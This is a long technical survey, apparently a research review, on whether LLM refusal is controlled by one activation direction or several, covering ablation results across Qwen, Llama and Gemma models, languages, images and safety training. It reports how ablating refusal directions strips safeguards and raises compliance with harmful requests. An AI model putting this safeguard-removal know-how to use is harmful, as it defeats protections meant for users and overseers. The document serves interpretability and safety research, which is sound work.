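| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 / 56 / 56 | 45 / 63 / 91 | 52 / 83 / 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23 / 28 / 34 | 2 / 22 / 37 | 20 / 62 / 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | Not tested | 0 / 9 / 12 | 6 / 17 / 19 |

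In Qwen3 8B, none of the single directions raised the rate above 23%, while three kernel directions raised it to 62%. Winninger concludes that one direction is enough for small models but not for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

Which directions are used matters more than how many. In Qwen3 8B, going from one direction to five added 53 points with the kernel method but only 11 with the cone. In Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 1.7B, three kernel directions did no better than one, but five raised the rate by about 20 points. In Qwen3 14B, no method reached 20%, even with extra directions.

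Ablating random directions left refusal in the two largest models unchanged, but this control is as weak as the one Sharma and colleagues used. In Qwen3 8B, ablating ten random directions removes, on average, only about 0.24% of an activation's squared length.

Winninger also ablated the lower-ranked directions without the first one, and the effect on refusal was much smaller. The kernel directions therefore add to the effect of the main direction but don't replace it, unlike the directions in a cone, which are alternatives to one another.

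Addition gave similar results in Qwen3 8B, where only the first direction reliably induced refusal. The second induced it for some requests but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the others had almost no effect. Winninger is unsure whether these results come from a mistake in his implementation or a misunderstanding of the subspace.

If the lower-ranked directions were separate triggers for refusal, as in the model with two coordinates, adding each of them should have caused refusals. They may instead carry information the model uses to detect harmful requests, such as the request's topic or language. Removing that information would reduce refusals, but adding it to a harmless request wouldn't make the model treat the request as harmful. This explanation fits how the method selects directions, but nobody has tested it.

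### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Wang and colleagues | Winninger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B, four sizes of Qwen3 |
| Written reasoning before the reply | No | Yes, in Qwen3 |
| Directions | SVD, PCA, k-means | Kernel, cone, topic, mean |
| Choice of layers for ablation | The middle third of the network | Layers where the predictor was most accurate |
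| What counts as success | A coherent reply that doesn't refuse | A reply with harmful information |
| Check for damage | Incoherent replies count as failures | A separate test of knowledge |

Other results don't support Winninger's explanation that model size is responsible. In his table, ablating the mean vector works on 65% of requests in Qwen2.5 7B but 7% in Qwen3 8B, which is barely larger. Wollschläger and colleagues reached 76% with the mean vector in Qwen2.5 14B, and Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

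Unlike those models, Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it replies. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested single-direction ablation on four reasoning models, including Qwen3 8B. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, far more than the losses Arditi and colleagues had found on general benchmarks.

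They also showed that the reasoning influences whether the model complies. For each prompt, they sampled five reasoning traces and five replies to each trace, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. In a distilled Llama 8B (a model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning), the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.21 across all the replies to a prompt and 0.11 among replies that shared a trace. This drop is partly because samples of five replies tend to understate the spread. But small samples can't explain why, for some prompts, the model always complied after one trace and always refused after another.

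*Beyond a Single Direction* measured how much a model's reasoning changes the effect of a one-vector intervention. The researchers steered the same distilled Llama 8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. The steered model complied with 39% of the requests when the researchers kept its original reasoning fixed, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under the intervention. When they stopped steering but kept the new reasoning, the model complied with 48%.

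The researchers take the 39% as a sign that refusal isn't mediated by one direction alone. But the vector failed to overcome text that argued for refusing, not a second direction, and the same vector achieved 94% once it could influence that text. A low success rate in a reasoning model is therefore evidence of extra dimensions only if the intervention also covers the reasoning. Winninger's edited models wrote their own reasoning, so an intervention that missed the reasoning can't explain his 7%, although Qwen3 may respond differently from the distilled Llama.

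The choice of layer is a more likely cause of the failures in the 14-billion-parameter model. Winninger calls his selection method "extremely basic", and a layer where a predictor separates prompts well is not necessarily one where an intervention works well. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a 91% success rate on Qwen3 14B after ablating a single mean vector selected by its effect on refusal, compared with 6% for the mean vector and 19% for five kernel directions in Winninger's table. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, but a gap this large makes it hard to attribute the failures to a lack of dimensions.

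In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the choice of layer mattered more in Qwen3 8B than in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved their vector from the chosen layer to a neighbouring one in Qwen3 8B, refusals of emotional but harmless requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0%. At the last layer, the rate was 24.5%, slightly higher than with no intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neighbouring layer worked almost as well as the chosen one (7.8% against 7.3%).

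The comparison between methods is also uneven. Winninger switched off Qwen3's reasoning when he trained the cone directions, and he used a different set of harmful prompts from the one he used for the kernel. The kernel's data came partly from HarmBench, which he also used to test every method. If the training and test prompts overlapped, the kernel directions would have had an advantage over the cone. He also ran all the models in compressed 4-bit form, which makes their calculations less precise.

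Differences in scoring probably explain less of the gap between the two studies. Winninger counts a reply as a success only if it contains harmful information. Wang and colleagues would also count one that tries to help with a break-in but offers nothing useful. A single vector could therefore look weaker in Winninger's study just because the replies are vague. But he applied the same standard to every method, and five kernel directions still reached 73%. His two judge models agreed on 84% of replies, and he reports that neither was clearly better. A simple phrase list would have been less reliable, since *Beyond a Single Direction* found that one detected only 36% of the refusals in 50 hand-labelled replies from its reasoning model.

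Qwen3 8B's MMLU score remained stable as Winninger removed more directions, so damage to the model doesn't easily explain the gain. Qwen3 14B's score fell for reasons he couldn't identify, another sign that the intervention didn't work properly there.

The result for Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, holds up best against these objections. Three kinds of single vector gave success rates between 62% and 67%, and Wollschläger and colleagues got 69% for the same model, both with the mean vector and with one found using gradients. One kernel direction reached 77%, and five reached 96%. The 19-point gain is large compared with the reported margin of about five points. It doesn't prove that more than one direction is needed, because some other single vector, perhaps a combination of the five, might do as well.

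### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether controlling refusal requires a subspace, researchers should compare the best subspace and the best single vector they can find. Both studies instead compared subspaces with vectors that a particular method ranked first. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B would be the natural models to use, and researchers could switch Qwen3 8B's written reasoning on and off.

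To test whether refusal needs several directions, researchers could first find a subspace whose ablation stops most refusals, such as the five kernel directions, and then search inside it for the single direction whose ablation stops the most. That direction should do nearly as well as all five if the model's decision depends on one weighted sum of the five components, and clearly worse if refusal needs several directions. The search should allow a different direction at each layer, since Chua and colleagues found that the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes with depth.

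The subspaces should also be nested, with each larger one containing the smaller ones, as in the sweep that Reblitz-Richardson ran on moral directions. SVD and the kernel method give nested subspaces, but k-means doesn't, because all the cluster centres can move when the number of clusters changes. With k-means, an improvement from two clusters to three could therefore come from better directions rather than from an extra one.

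Each comparison also needs to control for how much the intervention disturbs the model. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, compared directions at equal divergence on neutral text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions had no effect on refusal at moderate strength, but one of them partly suppressed it once the added vector was longer than the activation.

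Random subspaces drawn evenly from the whole space make a poor control, because activations near the decision occupy little of it. At a closing template token in four models, Reblitz-Richardson found that the activations varied as if they had only about 9 to 15 equally important dimensions. When he drew random directions to match this variation, the 95th percentile of the cosine between pairs was 0.41 to 0.51, compared with the chance level of 0.012 that he gives for fully random directions. Removing matched directions takes away much more of what the model computes, so they are a stricter control for a refusal subspace.

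The test set should contain several hundred harmful prompts that weren't used to find the directions. With 400 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Testing every intervention on the same prompts makes comparisons between them more precise. Judges should score refusal, harmful content and coherence separately, so that a vague answer doesn't count as a refusal.

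If the subspace still controlled refusal better than any one vector, comparing which requests each direction affects would help show whether the directions belong to separate mechanisms or contribute to one decision.

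## How safety training shapes the number of directions

Most counts of refusal directions come from finished chat models, so they may reflect how developers taught those models to refuse. Many refusals in safety training data begin with the same few words. Labunets argues that this repetition is one reason a single vector can remove refusal. If so, training on more varied refusals should spread refusal over more directions.

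### From repeated first words to one direction

Supervised safety training pairs harmful prompts with refusals and adjusts the model's weights to make those refusals more probable. Labunets analyses only the first token of each refusal. To predict it, the model scores every token k in its vocabulary by the dot product of the final activation h with a vector wₖ, then converts the scores into probabilities pₖ. If the refusal begins with token r, the training error is −log pᵣ, and its gradient with respect to h is

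g = Σ pₖwₖ − wᵣ.

Training pushes h against this gradient, towards wᵣ and away from the average vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes activations towards the same vector on every prompt, but if the openings vary, it pushes them in different directions.

Labunets measures the variety of first tokens using a matrix with one row per refusal, which has a 1 in the column for that refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. He proves that the stable rank of this matrix is the number of refusals divided by the number that begin with the most common first token. For 80 refusals, the stable rank is 1 if all begin with "I", 1.33 if 60 do, and 16 if 16 different first tokens each occur five times.

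That result is exact, but the link from first tokens to activations in the middle of the network is approximate. Labunets proves that stable rank can change only by a limited factor between layers if the same well-behaved linear map carries every prompt's gradient backwards. In a real transformer the map differs from prompt to prompt, and the limits multiply across layers and can become too loose to be useful. He therefore fitted one shared map to the gradients of 80 prompts, but even on those prompts it reproduced the middle-layer gradients with a relative error of 59%.

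The theory also leaves out the rest of each refusal and the combined effect of many training steps. It covers only supervised training, but most chat models also go through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

### Do training steps move activations along the refusal direction?

Labunets tested the theory on OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 60 harmful prompts, he took one tiny training step on the first token of a reply, recorded how the prompt's activation changed, and restored the original weights. He then compared these changes with the usual differences between the activations for harmful prompts and the average activation for harmless ones.

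Training steps on refusals moved the middle-layer activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps on harmful replies or random English words moved them the opposite way. For refusals, the changes and the harmful-minus-harmless differences had similar stable ranks, around 1 to 3. The main axis of the changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction in layer 7, far above chance in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The smaller directions matched less well. In layer 7, their overlap with the refusal subspace depended more on the prompt collection than on whether the reply was a refusal.

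These results don't establish that training created the direction, because the model had already learned to refuse. Training it to begin with a random word makes its usual refusal less likely, so we would expect activations to move against the refusal direction wherever that direction came from. Applying the same training steps to the base model, before any chat training, would test this more directly.

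### Varying how refusals begin

Labunets then varied the refusals' opening words without changing the model. He paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 phrases, each starting with a different token. The stable rank of the gradients rose with pool size and was about 2.3 times as high in layer 7 as in the last layer. This supports the link between first words and gradients, but not yet the link to refusal.

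He next kept the model fixed and compared groups of 80 prompts, chosen so that the openings of their refusals in a public dataset were more varied in some groups than in others. When the openings were more varied, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablating the mean vector increased harmful replies less, though the effect on refusal itself was slight. However, the model's own refusals were much less varied than those in the dataset. The groups also contained different prompts, so differences in topic or style could explain both results.

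In the most informative experiment, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals used to train each copy began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each used equally often. He compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions, so that none refused far more than the others. Copies trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating their mean vector removed less refusal.

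He also followed two copies throughout training. Ablation reduced refusal by at most 55 percentage points (22 questions) in the copy with 8 openings and 37.5 points (15 questions) in the copy with 16. In both copies, ablation was most effective during a short period of training and less effective afterward. The length of training therefore matters too, and copies with different openings needed different numbers of steps to reach 60%.

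The experiment is evidence that varied openings make refusal harder to remove by ablating one vector. It doesn't show that refusal now needs several directions, because Labunets never ablated more than one. A better single vector might have worked, or refusal might have become harder to remove with a subspace of any size. He also tested each vector on the prompts he had used to compute it, so the results may overstate its effect on new prompts.

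Labunets's comparison of OLMo's successive versions suggests that stable rank only partly explains how much refusal ablation removes. After supervised training, the model had nearly the same refusal direction and stable rank as the later versions, but ablation removed much less refusal. Data and training objectives changed between versions, so the cause is unclear. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

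A model may not need varied refusal openings to learn several independent refusal directions. The models that Coalson and Hong trained gained several, although their target refusals probably had repetitive openings. Those refusals came from the original model, and a keyword filter removed replies that didn't look like refusals. Their training differed by ablating the old directions, so the model couldn't use them to lower its error.

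The training method can also change where the direction points. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained three base models with ordinary supervised examples, examples that reason about safety before answering, and pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. In all three models, the direction from reasoning examples differed most from the other two. This fits Labunets's emphasis on how replies begin, since these examples start with reasoning, but the study didn't count directions. Pan and colleagues counted directions in the shift in activations, not directions that control refusal.

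### Models that refuse before safety training

Base models already refuse many harmful requests, which suggests that safety training may not create the refusal direction. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

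Kissane and colleagues then took refusal directions from both versions of each model and applied them to the base version. Adding either direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests and also caused refusals of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the direction nearly eliminated refusal. They conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

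The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Its training data came from web pages collected before ChatGPT's release, so it should contain few or no ChatGPT refusals. Ablation didn't stop the base model from refusing, but ablating the chat model's own direction did stop the chat model. The base model's direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. Chat training may have created a new mechanism, but LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeats the request.

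Base models may have had some safety training too. Commenters on the post *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Google filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen2's data included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. The same may be true of Qwen 1.5. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to pretraining cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to between 1.01% and 2.92%, before any fine-tuning. But such data can't explain every refusal, because Pythia 12B, trained on an older public collection of text, still refused 13% of harmful requests. One of the researchers behind the post suspects that such models imitate a common kind of sentence online, in which someone apologises for not knowing how to help.

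These results are compatible with Labunets's mechanism if the repetition occurred in pretraining. Stock ChatGPT refusals in the pretraining data of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 could have concentrated refusal in one direction before chat training began, while LLaMA 1's data contained more varied refusals. Nobody has tested this. Labunets found little refusal and no effective direction in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, but he used only one method to estimate the direction and doesn't rule out other directions.

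A direction that works in both versions of a model can belong to a different mechanism in each. Suppose a base model refuses when the first coordinate of an activation exceeds 1.5, and its harmful prompts average (2, 0). Chat training then adds a second signal that moves the harmful average to (2, 2), and the model now refuses when the second coordinate exceeds 1.5. Harmless prompts stay at (0, 0).

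| Direction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, (2, 2) | Add to harmless prompts in the base model | First coordinate becomes 2, so it refuses |
| Chat, (2, 2) | Ablate from harmful prompts in the base model | First coordinate falls to 1, so it answers |
| Base, (2, 0) | Add to harmless prompts in the chat model | Second coordinate stays 0, so it answers |

The chat direction passes both tests in the base model even though chat training created a new signal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that refusal directions from trained models worked in base models, but those from base models had little effect on trained ones. The truthfulness direction was similar in base and trained models and worked in both. So chat training seems to change refusal more than truthfulness, although a noisy estimate of the base model's refusal direction could also produce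 the asymmetry.

Safety training therefore doesn't have to create the idea of refusing, or even the first direction that controls it. In models like Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, training still has to make refusal more frequent and probably connect it more reliably to signs of harm, as Arditi and colleagues' comparison with base models also suggested. In LLaMA 1, safety training may have added a new route to refusal.

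### Are safety subspaces distinct?

Some methods for protecting safety during later training assume that safety occupies its own subspace, which developers could leave untouched while teaching the model new skills. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models, mainly by examining changes to the models' weights.

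They subtracted the base model's weights from those of its chat version, applied SVD to the difference in each weight matrix, and took the leading directions as the candidate safety subspace. They also built a second candidate from models they had trained only on safe replies. If such a subspace were specific to safety, it should matter more for harmful training than for training on mathematics.

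Ponkshe and colleagues trained each chat model further, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful examples. They kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace, then compared the results with those from keeping the part inside a random subspace of equal size. The table shows the results when each subspace had a quarter of the possible directions. Accuracy is measured on school mathematics after training on the mathematics problems. Harm is a judge model's score, from 1 to 5, after training on the harmful examples.

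| Model | Accuracy: before / random / candidate / full change | Harm: before / random / candidate / full change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 / 0.17 / 0.21 / 0.36 | 2.80 / 3.05 / 3.29 / 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 / 0.50 / 0.53 / 0.61 | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.80 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.72 | 1.47 / 1.50 / 1.71 / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 1.30 / 1.40 / 1.56 / 2.12 |
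| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 / 0.30 | 1.74 / 1.91 / 2.34 / 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect general learning. Results from the two smallest models support this. In the three larger ones, the candidate subspace clearly increased harm compared with the random one, but raised or lowered accuracy by only 0.01. Accuracy had less room to improve in these models, so the difference between the effects on harm and accuracy may not be meaningful. Still, these results are weaker evidence against a link with safety than the conclusion suggests.

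Both kinds of training change had the same share of their squared length inside the candidate subspace, and this share was no larger than in a random subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the change inside the candidate subspace. This reduced both harm and accuracy, and it reduced harm no more selectively than removing random directions did.

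A low harm score could also come from a model that refuses everything. Ponkshe and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often two of the models refused harmless XSTest prompts. The rates stayed around 3–4% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 5–6% in Qwen2.5 3B, whichever part of the change they kept or removed. General knowledge scores also remained stable. Over-refusal therefore probably doesn't explain the low harm scores in those two models, but the researchers didn't test the other three for it.

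They also compared whole subspaces using an overlap score, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. The change from harmful training overlapped more with the change from mathematics training than with the change from alignment. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from harmful training and alignment should overlap most, since they affect safety in opposite ways. The result was similar for activations, where two collections of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems.

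However, the overlap of activations is a poor test for a refusal direction. Suppose every harmful prompt has the activation (10, 1), every harmless one has (10, −1), and the model refuses when the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. The main directions of the two groups have a cosine of 0.98 and an overlap score of 0.96 because both groups share a large first coordinate. But the second coordinate fully separates the groups and alone determines whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues also took activations from the last token of the generated reply, after the model had already refused or answered.

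The weight subspaces can also contain a refusal direction without being specific to safety. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a quarter of the directions is 1,024, and one of these might control refusal while others help with mathematics. Keeping or removing all of them would then affect both. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model, but they reject the stronger claim that such directions form a stable subspace that affects only safety and survives further training.

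### A training comparison that would decide

Researchers can't tell from released chat models whether training determines the number of directions, because developers rarely disclose their safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) focuses on base models for this reason. The order of training can also affect general ability. Son and colleagues trained models to refuse both unsafe and unanswerable questions, and found that training on safety first damaged this ability, while training on unanswerable questions first largely preserved it.

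A better comparison would start from one base model with public pretraining data, such as Pythia. Researchers would train several copies on the same harmful prompts and the same number of refusals. The refusals would all open the same way for one copy, open in many ways for another, and share one opening followed by varied explanations for a third. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, shows that this kind of control is feasible by comparing two models that differed only in whether their safety training taught them to refuse or to give the safest useful answer.

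For each copy, researchers would compare the best single vector with the best subspace. They should repeat the training with different random seeds and compare copies at the same refusal rate and after the same number of training steps. If Labunets is right, the gap between one vector and a subspace should widen as the openings become more varied, and varying only the explanations should have less effect. If pretraining fixes the number of directions, the gap should be similar in every copy, and the directions should already work in the base model.

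Researchers could use the same copies to test the sceptical view that safety can't be separated from general learning. They would train the copies further on mathematics, then check whether the old directions still control refusal and whether removing them lowers accuracy. If a direction still controlled refusal and removing it didn't lower accuracy, that would count against the sceptical view. If the direction moved with each new round of training, one vector could still control refusal in any given model, but developers couldn't protect refusal by preserving a fixed subspace.

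## Does one direction hold across languages, images and tool use?

Most of the refusal directions discussed so far come from English chat prompts. If refusal is a single direction, the same vector should also control refusal when a user writes in Thai, shows the model a picture or asks it to use a tool. If the vector fails on such inputs, they may rely on a separate direction, which would add a dimension to refusal. They could instead share the English direction but have a different average activation, so that the experimenter measures from the wrong zero point. The shared direction could also appear in a different layer from the one the experimenter examined.

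### Fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese and Yoruba. They tested chat models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 572 harmful prompts per language, then translated the replies into English for a classifier to score.

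Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful prompts in every model and language. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B's compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Ablating a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages in which the models normally refuse. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance with harmful prompts to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba. This shows that the direction can restore refusals of harmful prompts, but not that adding it makes models refuse harmless prompts in other languages.

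The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel around the layers where they controlled refusal best. This is weaker evidence than the ablations because the prompts are translations. The harmful and harmless sets therefore differ in topic in the same way in every language, which alone would make the differences in means similar.

### Weaker separation outside English

Models refuse less reliably outside English, which is puzzling if languages share one refusal direction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups form tight, distant clusters, and 0 means they overlap. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts each model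 answered without intervention, followed by the silhouette score.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 / 0.50 | 9.6 / 0.39 | 0.4 / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 / 0.22 | 13.5 / 0.24 | 1.4 / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 / 0.23 | 14.9 / 0.20 | 3.1 / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 / 0.24 | 21.0 / 0.21 | 4.5 / 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2 / 0.25 | 23.4 / 0.22 | 7.9 / 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 / 0.32 | 74.0 / 0.29 | 56.6 / 0.23 |

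English has the best separation by silhouette score in all three models, but the scores don't explain the differences in compliance among the other languages. In Llama, German has the lowest score of the six and the lowest compliance after English, while Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the highest compliance. One likely reason is that the silhouette score counts distances in every dimension, whereas refusal should depend on how far a prompt moves activations along the refusal direction.

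In a more direct experiment, researchers plotted the models' activations and found that harmful prompts the models answered lay between those they refused and harmless prompts. They then computed the average activation for answered harmful prompts minus the average for refused ones. Subtracting this vector from the activations for the answered prompts restored refusal in at least 75% of cases in each of six languages and three models. This is consistent with a shared direction that harmful prompts in these languages activate too weakly, although the subtracted vector may differ from the refusal direction.

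### Bashkir, Tajik and the choice of layer

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model answered in each language after she ablated a direction estimated in one of them.

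| Direction ablated | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English and Belarusian directions transfer well. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance by 47 points in Belarusian and 28 in English, so Ivanova's conclusion that it doesn't reliably control refusal in any language is too strong. Ivanova concludes the same about the Bashkir direction, which had no effect in English. Ablating it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

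The English refusal direction affects refusal in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding it lowered compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ablating it could raise compliance only slightly, because compliance was already so high. Estimating a refusal direction from Bashkir prompts fails because the model answers most harmful requests in Bashkir, which leaves few refusals to estimate it from.

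Ivanova may also have compared the languages at the wrong layer. The comparison used layer 30, where the English direction worked best. At that layer, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one, but the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with it. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25.

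Measuring at one fixed layer can make a shared direction look absent. For example, a model might refuse when the second coordinate of its activation is large enough in a late layer. If harmful English prompts raise this coordinate by layer 30 but harmful Bashkir prompts raise it only later, a measurement at layer 30 will miss the direction in Bashkir, even though both languages use it.

| Layer | Average shift, English | Average shift, Bashkir | Cosine |
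|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (0, 4) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 37 | (0, 6) | (2, 6) | 0.95 |

Ablating the English direction, (0, 1), at every layer stops refusal in both languages, but ablating Bashkir's layer 30 direction, (1, 0), leaves refusal intact in both. Ivanova found the same asymmetry, and one refusal direction is enough to produce it. A researcher who looked only at layer 30 would mistakenly conclude that the two languages use unrelated directions, and the Bashkir ablation would seem to support this.

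The only evidence for this explanation in Qwen2.5 14B is cosine similarity. A peak chosen from many layers and several tokens will be somewhat high by chance, and similarity in late layers may reflect the words the model is about to write. A direct test would be to ablate and add the Bashkir direction from layers 35 to 40 and check whether refusal changes in English and Bashkir. Even within English, the choice of layer and token can determine the result. Wang and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the chosen vector cut refusal from 99% to 2%, but ablating two differences in means from other positions left it at 100% and 55%.

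The quality of the translations is also uncertain. Ivanova checked the machine translations using related languages she knows (Russian, Turkish and Persian), and she was least confident about Bashkir. A model might answer a request because a bad translation obscured its meaning.

### Spoken requests and split requests

Models that accept images, audio and video usually convert each input into vectors that a language model can process alongside text. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal keeps the same direction across these inputs in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. They converted 520 harmful text instructions into other forms without changing their meaning. A computer voice read the instructions aloud, and images and videos displayed them as black text on white. In mixed versions, the text referred to "the thing in the image" and the image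 contained the missing word.

The model refused over 90% of requests that used only one type of input, but only 74% to 84% of those that combined text with an image, audio or video. The researchers computed a harmful-minus-harmless vector for each type of input and compared it with the vector for text. For images, audio and video alone, the cosines with the text vector were 0.90 to 0.97, and the vectors were 85% to 101% as long as the text vector. For mixed inputs, the cosines were 0.73 to 0.86, and the vectors were only 45% to 72% as long. The drop in length explained 88% of the variation in how strongly the vectors expressed the text direction, and the change in angle explained about 10%.

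They then applied PCA to the seven vectors (text, image, audio, video and the three mixtures). The first component explained about 80% of the variance and separated the long vectors from the short ones, so they interpret it as the intensity of refusal. They interpret the second component as a modality bias, because it separated text and audio from images and video. They conclude that the vectors lie in a plane spanned by a pure refusal direction and a bias direction.

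This plane does not necessarily mean that refusal has two dimensions, because activations can vary along an axis that has no effect on refusal. The 80% figure also describes differences between seven averages, not between individual prompts.

Causal tests suggest that the text direction is enough for mixed inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues added the text vector, the average of all the vectors, or the first direction from an uncentred SVD. The table gives averages over the three mixtures.

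| Vector added | Harmful requests refused, weak dose | Harmless requests answered, weak dose | Harmful requests refused, strong dose | Harmless requests answered, strong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 95.2% | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| Text | 91.9% | 93.7% | 99.9% | 38.8% |
| Average | 91.4% | 93.1% | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| SVD | 92.4% | 93.7% | 99.8% | 46.2% |

The researchers prefer the SVD vector because it causes less over-refusal. But it clearly outperforms the text vector only at the strong dose, where the model rejects most harmless requests whichever vector they add. At the weak dose, all three vectors perform about equally well. The SVD vector is also a single direction, so even a real advantage would come from a better estimate of one direction rather than from an extra dimension.

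### Subtracting the effect of an image

Photographs are a harder test than written requests displayed as images, because the model has to recognise harm from what they show instead of from wording. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed refusal directions from text and used them to make image models refuse to caption unsafe pictures. In most layers, strengthening the direction made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But it could also cause severe over-refusal. At layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, it made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

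They traced the problem to an offset that images share. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe images had activations far along the text refusal direction, as if every image were a harmful request. To estimate the offset, they averaged the activations for plain, randomly coloured images, which have no content that could be safe or unsafe. They then subtracted this average from each real image's activation.

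Suppose refusal lies along the first axis, and the average activation is (0, 0) for harmless text and (4, 0) for harmful text. Coloured images average (7, 3), a safe photograph is at (6, 3) and an unsafe one is at (9, 3). Measured from zero, both photographs have a larger refusal component (6 and 9) than harmful text (4). Measured from the average of the coloured images, the safe photograph is at −1 and the unsafe one at 2. The photographs differ by 3 either way, so the direction already separated them and only the zero point was wrong. The affine version of ablation makes the same kind of correction.

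D'Incà and colleagues strengthened refusal only when the corrected component was positive. The table gives the percentages of safe and unsafe images that each model refused to caption, with and without the correction.

| Model | No intervention, safe / unsafe | Without correction, safe / unsafe | With correction, safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
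| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

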